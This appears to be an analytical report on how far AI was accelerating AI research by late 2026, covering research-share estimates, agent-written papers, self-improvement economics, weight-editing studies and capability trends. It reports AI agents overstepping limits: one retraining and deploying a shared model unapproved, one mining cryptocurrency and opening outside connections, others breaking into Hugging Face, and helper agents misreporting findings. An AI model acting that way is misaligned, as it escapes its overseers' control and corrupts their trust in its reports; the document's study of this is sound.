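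Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI for the 26%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned the levels by examining Slack messages and other work records. It put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

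Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But a share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If a share $f$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But AI also helps with most of the remaining work. If 90% of the work became 2.25 times as fast, the whole would be twice as fast. These calculations assume that the shares measure time and that the steps happen one after another, but a scale based on work records guarantees neither. Still, Anthropic has already noticed this effect in code review, which became the bottleneck once Claude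 was writing most of the code.

This helps explain why a company can use AI in nearly everything it does and still see a modest overall gain. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR's range of 1.3 to 3 from that autumn is compatible with both this judgement and a somewhat larger effect.

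In October 2025, Sam Altman set a target for OpenAI to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the target "according to our measurements". It uses "intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

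OpenAI thus wrote the forecast, defined the outcome and judged the result. Its data do show heavy use of agents, which by mid-August worked 3.1 eight-hour days in its research organisation for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers agents could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed idea counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

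The agents also needed human intervention at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and an intern should be able to do tasks several times that long. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so the increase wasn't all due to agents. The company expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

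### Research with a score and without one

Anthropic's most impressive research result came from a problem with a clear score. It asked agents to work out how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

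For example, if the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% with perfect training, a result of 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic's agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computation and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

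In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that had no score to optimize. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The papers' findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't have learned them in training or looked them up. Each agent had six days, full internet access, $3,000 for the language model and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

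One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data, as happened to the shop that began selling furniture. The researchers gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the second 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken GPU machines, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final version. The agents didn't fake results. Helper agents misreported findings five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

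The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent working on changed data considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had other AI systems review its drafts, and its own reviewer rejected the paper in ten successive rounds. Each time, the agent added caveats or further checks instead of starting over, although it finished with 59% of its language-model budget unspent.

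The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its initial ideas were good, and both graders said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones. The agents did worse when an idea failed and they had to improve or replace it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on changed data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check that their setup hadn't caused the earlier poor results. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with a real change in it, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

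The researchers had surveyed 12 of their co-authors beforehand. The median forecast was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, so most expected the agents to fall short. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Even specialists in testing agents underestimated how well they could do engineering in the summer of 2026.

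Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred those. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Still, scores as low as 1 and 2 are unlikely to be the result of biased graders marking down good papers.

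Anthropic got a similar result when it tested models' research judgement. It chose 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, released the following spring, won 64%. But on 127 moments at which the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. AI is therefore getting better at noticing when a researcher is going wrong, but it is not a better researcher overall.

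People disagree about how much this weakness matters for the speed of progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the design behind today's language models come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up research a lot even if people always had to choose the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be essential to faster progress.

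### Can the loop sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it may not follow, because progress can slow even when machines do all the research if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

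They therefore ask a narrower question. Would AI progress keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing? They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which produces still better algorithms. The loop is strong enough if

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

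- $r$ is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so $r \approx 1$.
- $k$ is how much better algorithms raise capability, measured in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate $k \approx 6.5$, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds $6.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 4.5$ points.
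- $e$ is how much one more point adds to research effort, and hardly anyone has measured it.

The condition is therefore $e > 1/6.5$, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI added nothing to productivity at the start and made researchers four times as productive at the end, as Anthropic's employees had said:

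$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

That is 9% per point, which isn't enough to sustain the pace of improvement on its own. With $r = 1$, research effort has to double every time algorithmic efficiency doubles, or the pace falls. The 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency add only about 48% to research effort, so the rest has to come from more people and chips. Progress can still be fast, and AI can still be speeding it up, but it would slow down if those other inputs stopped growing.

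Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its conclusion depends heavily on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. They list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Research effort needed per point |
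|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% could easily be wrong too. If Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast, as the company judged in August, the figure is below about 4%. If its employees were 12 times as productive, as they told METR in October, it would be almost exactly 15% over the same 16 points. But the employees were using a newer model, which would presumably spread the gain over more points, and METR gave their answers little weight. On the best available evidence, the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself by the autumn of 2026, but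 the margin is too small to justify much confidence about 2027, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising.

They also list the 64% from Anthropic's test of research judgement among the best evidence for an acceleration, but don't mention that Anthropic had picked moments when the person had gone wrong. The evidence for a strong loop is therefore weaker than it looks from that number.

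Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that one's computation almost to zero would nearly halve the total, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results using few resources, as autoresearch does.

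This could also produce an acceleration that few people outside the laboratories notice. AI might become much better at improving training code, mathematics and software while remaining mediocre at messier work. The supply of chips may also limit how quickly AI can improve itself, because better ideas still have to be tested in experiments that need computing power. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay before a better model can help with research. A company first has to train, evaluate and deploy the model, and some of the potential gain may be lost during those steps.

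Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computation, which combines better algorithms with more computing power, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are about different events. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an AI system could build its own successor without causing any lasting acceleration, because the successor might be only slightly better and take just as long to build.

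## 2026: agents that train or change models unasked, and how people reacted

In all of those projects, people had asked the agents to work on models. In an experiment that the security lab Irregular published on 16 September 2026, a coding agent was asked only to fix an application that gave wrong answers, and it retrained a model to do so.

### How the kelp agent came to train a model

Organisations increasingly run open-weight models on their own machines, which can save money, keeps their data in-house and gives them more control. An organisation with one capable model may well use it for several jobs. Irregular built a small system of this kind, in which a coding agent and the application it maintained ran on copies of the same model.

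The application had to turn plain English into kelp, the invented query language. For the request "in table rows add rating minus 1.09 as a new column", the right answer was:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

No model could have learned kelp, an invented query language, from its training data, so the application's initial score of 0% isn't surprising. The invented language also made it easier to tell how much the agent's repair had added, because an application that translated into a real query language would have got many requests right from the start.

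The agent had the model's weights, training tools and a means of deployment. It concluded that the wrong answers came from the shared model, so it fine-tuned the model and replaced the original with the new version, both for the application and for later copies of itself. It also had the application's code and a way to test it, so it could instead have changed the software around the model, for example by writing a program that builds kelp queries from fixed rules.

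Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification", which could suggest that the agent set out to change itself. A simpler explanation is that it had to repair a translator that happened to use the same model as the agent. If Irregular had given the translator its own model, the same repair would not have changed the agent's weights.

### What made training more or less likely

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

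An agent can be inclined to retrain a model before it is good at retraining. It can propose fine-tuning in one sentence, but to complete the update it must prepare suitable examples, run the training without errors, check the result and swap the models without breaking the application. Better models will probably narrow the gap between inclination and skill.

A human engineer might have chosen the same repair, since fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something new and is reasonable if she has the tools and sees no easier fix. But at most companies she would ask before replacing a model that other services depend on. Irregular similarly says that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can make a lasting change that nobody separately approved. It also found that such an update can change the model's behaviour in unwanted ways, which then affect every service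 and agent running on it.

All of this happened in a laboratory, under conditions that Irregular had arranged. The experiment shows that some agents will retrain a model under those conditions, but not how often companies create them or how often agents outside a laboratory have done the same. A company could prevent the last step by not letting its coding agents overwrite model weights.

### Unrequested actions outside such experiments

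*Let It Flow*, a paper by developers at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that their agent ROME mined cryptocurrency. This is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody had designed a test to see whether it would happen. The developers also found that ROME had opened a connection from their servers to an outside computer. No task had called for either action.

The kelp agent retrained the translator to achieve what people had requested, whereas ROME's mining contributed nothing to any task its developers had set. It's hard to see why training by reward would have favoured mining, which earned no reward. The mining may have been a by-product of letting an agent try a great many commands, but nobody has established this.

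In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

### GPT-6 Astra repairs a small model

Two results from November 2026 are easy to confuse with Irregular's because a language model changed a model's weights in both, but researchers had asked for those changes.

On 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors at MIT published a blog post about weight-space programming, their term for a language model reading or changing a neural network's weights directly, without training it. In the post's best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model thousands of times smaller.

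The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text). Astra could use Python and test its ideas on practice problems. According to Inc. Russia, the successful session took about 20.3 hours. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Astra traced the repetition to two layers of the model and adjusted 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights (0.016%).

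| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Before the edit, the model finished only about 7% of its answers to MATH-500, so it could hardly have scored much higher, however much mathematics it knew. Astra removed an obstacle to using that knowledge. When the researchers tried the method on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, they got no significant improvement in mathematics. Ordinary mistakes in algebra don't seem to have a single cause that a small edit could remove.

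The size of the gain also depends on how the model picks its words. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, using settings that developers can adjust. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic who found that the improvement shrinks sharply under other settings. So although Astra multiplied the small model's score by six, it is misleading to say that it made the model six times better at mathematics.

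### How well the MIT results hold up

Within weeks, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated several of the other experiments in the blog post. In one, Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the video game *Breakout*, in a single reply and without running any code. The MIT researchers reported a score of 517. Goworek and colleagues got 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts.

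To check whether Astra was repeating a network it had seen in training, the researchers also asked it for networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on the new versions, so Astra must have worked from the rules it was given.

The networks resemble computer programs more than trained networks. Astra's *Breakout* network has only 815 nonzero weights. Its first layer computes where the ball will land, and the second moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested.

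Astra seems to devise a rule and then express it in weights, which works only if there is a suitable rule. There is no obvious rule for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks got about 50% of them right. A simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and a trained network of the same size got 97%.

The original *Breakout* comparison was also less impressive than it looked. The MIT researchers compared Astra's score of 517 with a trained network that scored only 25. Goworek and colleagues cite another team whose trained network scored about 679, although the two teams may have measured scores differently.

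Other tests gave mixed results on whether AI can do this with language models. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks of reading, writing and fixing weights. It concluded that the best agents could read small networks and write working ones, but "cannot yet patch language models". The agents also couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reported more positive results. Its editing models received examples of a task and wrote what the examples taught into a weaker model's weights. The edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but did worse when the wording of the task changed, and some runs never finished.

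These findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. The repetition in Qwen had a cause that Astra could locate, and Skianis and Likas gave their editors examples of what they wanted. An arbitrary fault in a language model may not have a single cause or a clear set of examples.

It's also uncertain how well models understand the networks they edit. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image-recognition networks and asked what they did. The model calculated some things correctly, such as that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it filled gaps by assuming the networks were trained on famous datasets. It identified a satellite-image network as one for animal photos, and interpreted an output as "frog" when the feature behind it responded most strongly to trees.

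Ahmed tested reading, not editing, and used a different model from the MIT researchers. His results still suggest another possible explanation for a successful edit, which is that the agent tried many changes, tested each one, and found something that worked without knowing why. This may not matter to a developer whose model works, but it matters for predicting whether agents can fix other faults, because trial and error works only when tests are easy to run and faults are simple.

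### A model that edits its own weights

In the MIT experiment, a strong model edited a weak one, and the blog post listed a model that edits itself as future work. Two weeks later, a team led from the University of Illinois reported doing this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). The team gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and to its graded answers on practice math problems.

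The model worked in sessions, during which its own thinking ran on the original weights and the edits affected only a test version. In a session, it could do up to 20 test runs and execute code 200 times. The researchers blocked every form of training, so the model had to decide on each change by reasoning about it. A session went roughly like this:

1. The model read a report on how it failed. In one session, 80.5% of its answers had run out of space, while 96% of those that finished were right.
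2. It examined its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and compared answers that finished with answers that didn't.
3. It wrote a small program to change some of the weights.
4. It answered the same problems with and without the change, and compared the results.
5. It revised the edit, submitted it or withdrew it.

One kind of edit is simple enough to write down. Let $u$ be the direction from the average hidden state of the finished answers to the average of the unfinished ones, scaled to length 1. If $W$ is a table of weights through which a layer writes its output, the edited version is

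$$W' = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

For any input, this reduces the part of the output that points along $u$ by the fraction $\alpha$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The model used $\alpha = 0.05$ in one early layer. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a statistically significant but very small gain.

For the main experiment, Fan and colleagues added a safeguard program that tested each edit on practice problems the model had no access to before the model could submit it. In five of the first eight sessions under this rule, the model withdrew its edit. The best of the other three edits raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, again because fewer answers ran out of space. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by only 0.5, which could be chance.

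Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the three submitted edits were separate attempts, and the later ones happened to be better. According to the paper's summary, accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, with each edit improving on the last, which may suggest that the model kept building on its own improvements. Three unrelated results would come out in rising order one time in six. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can improve itself repeatedly, which is what would matter most for an intelligence explosion.

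Fan and colleagues also claim that the ability emerges as models get larger. They gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion broke the test version with every edit it tried, and withdrew them all at the end. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest model tested measured something before editing.

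This comparison isn't quite fair, because the largest model also failed to improve itself at the answer length all four models shared, and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only when the researchers had it work with shorter answers, which left time for more tests. They did not report giving the smaller models the same help. The smaller models would probably have failed anyway, since they ran no tests or misused the ones they ran, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

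A second experiment is better evidence for the claim about size. In a copy of the model, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with very large random numbers, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found the faulty table and limited the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. None of the smaller models managed this.

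The model had also limited values in 19 healthy tables. This hurt accuracy, which rose to 55.0% when the researchers applied the model's change to the faulty table alone. The damage was unusually easy to find because the largest weight in the faulty table was 1,397 times the typical one, while this ratio did not exceed about 162 in any other table the model checked. An undamaged copy of the model did the repair, although Fan and colleagues compare the result to a broken robot that fixes itself.

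### The three studies side by side

| | Irregular | MIT | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people request a change to a model? | No, only correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| What did they supply? | Weights, training tools, a means of deployment | Weights, Python, practice problems, test runs | The same, with training blocked |
| Which model changed? | The one shared by the application and the agent | A much smaller one | A copy of the same model |
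| Who put the new version into use? | The agent | The researchers | Nobody outside the experiment |
| Have others replicated it? | No known replication | Yes for small networks, less clearly for the Qwen repair | None found by 26 November |

The last entry for Illinois comes from The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), which the newspaper's automated newsroom wrote. Ten days is a short time for anyone to repeat such a study. For the MIT post, Goworek and colleagues' four main findings are about writing and reading small networks and finding tampered models. They don't include the Qwen repair, the result that attracted the most attention.

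Only Irregular's study is about unasked training. The other two are more relevant to whether an AI can improve a model at all, and how. None of the three experiments found an AI that decides on its own to rewrite itself and keeps getting better, though combining them could easily give a reader that impression.

### Headlines and researchers

Irregular's researchers set up a situation to see what an agent would do, and it switched models. TechRadar called this a "phenomenon" and used the word "spots", which suggests that the researchers had noticed the switching while watching agents at work.

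Journalists had described other systems in a similar way. New Atlas's *Self-improving AI model has people talking* captioned a picture "AI is evolving – on its own". The article was about ASI-Evolve, a program from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designs variations of AI models, tests them and uses the results to choose the next ones, much as autoresearch does. Xu Weixian, one of its developers, told the Chinese site 36Kr that people always propose the purpose of the experiments and the core ideas.

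New Atlas also reported that one of the system's designs had raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. Those numbers measure how much the score rose, not how quickly, so they don't support New Atlas's conclusion that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself.

Some of the exaggeration starts with researchers. Fan and colleagues titled one part of their paper "Welcome to the Era of Self-Rewriting" and opened it with a line from a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing, who said that a machine able to alter its own instructions would have a mechanism for learning. The Rio Times points out that Turing went on to say, "but this of course does not get us very far."

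They conclude, more cautiously, that people should evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, including for safety, and confirm it before anyone uses it. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change a model at all, then evaluating the result. Both would put a person between training and deployment, where the kelp agent went ahead by itself.

The MIT blog post got a lot of attention. Hindustan Times reports that some observers imagined a future AI changing its own weights and setting off runaway self-improvement. Others hoped that AI could look inside new models and find bad behaviour before anyone used them. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do these things only because it had learned from earlier experiments in which people did them. He said the day the best models are fully understood will be the happiest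 of his life, but he thinks it is a long way off.

Goworek and colleagues similarly suspect that the ability is a side effect of training models to write code, and that newer models were also trained on more research about how neural networks work. They also tested the more hopeful idea by giving Astra the weights of small language models, some of which had been tampered with. It identified one kind of tampered model in 10 of 10 attempts and another in 7 of 10, but never found out what the tampering did. Detection alone is still useful, since people can then examine the flagged model more closely.

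Discussion on internet forums was often more sceptical than the headlines. One commenter who works on the subject complained that a paper on self-improving "hyperagents" was full of hype. The AI in that system rewrites the software around a language model but never changes the model's weights. Another commenter thought the important step would be for agents to measure reliably whether a change had helped. If they could do that, he expected self-improvement to follow eventually.

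The experiments with weights give this second view some support. The Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights could edit themselves, but they ignored or misused their own tests. The largest model did better mainly because it withdrew edits that didn't work. Still, a program can instantly check an answer to a mathematics problem against the known one. It's much harder to check whether a model has become a better researcher, and the agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues failed at roughly this kind of check.

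### Public opinion

Most people never heard of kelp or weight-space programming, and their opinion of AI had changed much earlier. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025.

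So the increase came in the months when people first tried chatbots and read about GPT-4. Over the following two years, AI systems went from failing at simple errands to winning medals in machine-learning competitions, but the share of Americans who were concerned hardly changed. Perhaps people had already formed an opinion, or most had no contact with agents.

People can also be concerned about AI without considering it an urgent problem. During 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 0.6% named computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem. A poll can therefore make the public look alarmed or indifferent, depending on the question. Neither figure measures what people would think of an agent that replaces a model without asking, because the questions were about AI in general.

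### Had anyone forecast this?

The question in the 2023 survey closest to Irregular's experiment was about fine-tuning a language model, and researchers gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2028. The kelp agent did something similar in 2026, though agents didn't always complete the update. The tools were already in place, which made the job easier, but the agent's instruction never mentioned fine-tuning, so it had to choose that step itself.

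The survey question is implicitly about fine-tuning that somebody has requested. Like most milestone questions, it concerns what AI will be able to do, so a researcher could have predicted the date exactly without considering whether an agent would fine-tune a model unprompted. Irregular's result therefore counts neither for nor against the forecasters.

The weight edits fit the question less well, because it specified both a goal (a higher benchmark score) and a method (fine-tuning). Astra reached the goal with another method, so the Qwen repair doesn't count on a strict reading, though a forecaster who cared about the result might reasonably disagree. The MIT researchers' remark about future work on a model that edits itself came true within two weeks, but it gave no date or probability, and the Illinois researchers may already have been working on such a model.

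Forecasting unasked training would need a question with a clear rule, such as "In how many of 100 maintenance tasks will an agent deploy a retrained model when the instructions don't mention training?" Forecasters would also have to predict what access companies will give their agents, because Irregular found that giving its agents training tools or an easier fix changed how likely they were to propose fine-tuning.

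## How the four years compare with expectations on each measure

Nobody has counted from year to year how often agents retrain models without being asked, so there is no trend to compare with a forecast. The two long series on general ability are Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizons. Business surveys and revenue figures track the use of AI in the economy. AI advanced much faster by some of these measures than by others.

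### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare models released years apart, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$, and that the two determine the score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is large if the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once a model is good enough. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through models that have scores on both of their benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach on a different scale, where GPT-5 is at about 150.

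A point on this scale has no meaning by itself, but Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with capability. Steady yearly gains on the ECI therefore correspond to roughly exponential growth in the time horizon. By their conversion, the ECI trend up to late 2025 was equivalent to the time horizon doubling about every four months.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The newest record is 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

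Claude Fable 5.2's record score is five to seven points above a trend of 14 points a year, or four to six months ahead of it. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for November 2026. Starting from o1, which scored 142.7 that December, the same rate gives 169. A slower rate of 6 points a year from o1-mini gives about 150. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the new record is a single data point. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini alone spans five points.

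The index didn't exist in 2022, so nobody forecast it before ChatGPT. The only available comparison is with its own earlier trend, which it has beaten since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so either the date is imprecise or something besides reasoning models contributed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the following six months. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

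The fourth measure was WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best, with no sign of a speed-up. Developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions, so the speed-up may be narrower than it appears from the other three measures. Those consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI may also have missed a real speed-up on WeirdML, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

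### Time horizons and a test of two trends

When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same (METR, 2026). On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. The biologist and AI consultant Fabricio Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets, and found in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) that one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 on the new ones. Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137, so the new tasks explain most of the change in the trend.

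The new figure may still be right, since METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which should give better estimates for strong models. But the change from 165 days to 131 is not evidence that AI sped up in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
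| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These values make it possible to test the long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues had found, a doubling every 207 days. METR's January figures gave a much shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. From a horizon of one hour, the two trends predict

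$$1 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 3.2 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 2^{346/89} \approx 14.8 \text{ hours}.$$

METR measured about 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 97 days. The result is much closer to the faster trend.

The comparison uses only two models, and METR's estimates for both are very uncertain, particularly for Opus 4.6, because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge it. METR also corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from before that correction, and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is from after it. If the correction also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by 20%, the doubling time would be 89 days instead of 97.

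Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only six hours, the doubling time would be 134 days, still shorter than the slower trend's 207 days. To match the slower trend, the horizon would have to be 3.2 hours, about a quarter of what METR measured. However, the 89-day trend deserves little credit as a forecast, because METR had fitted it to data that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which leaves Opus 4.6 as the only new data point.

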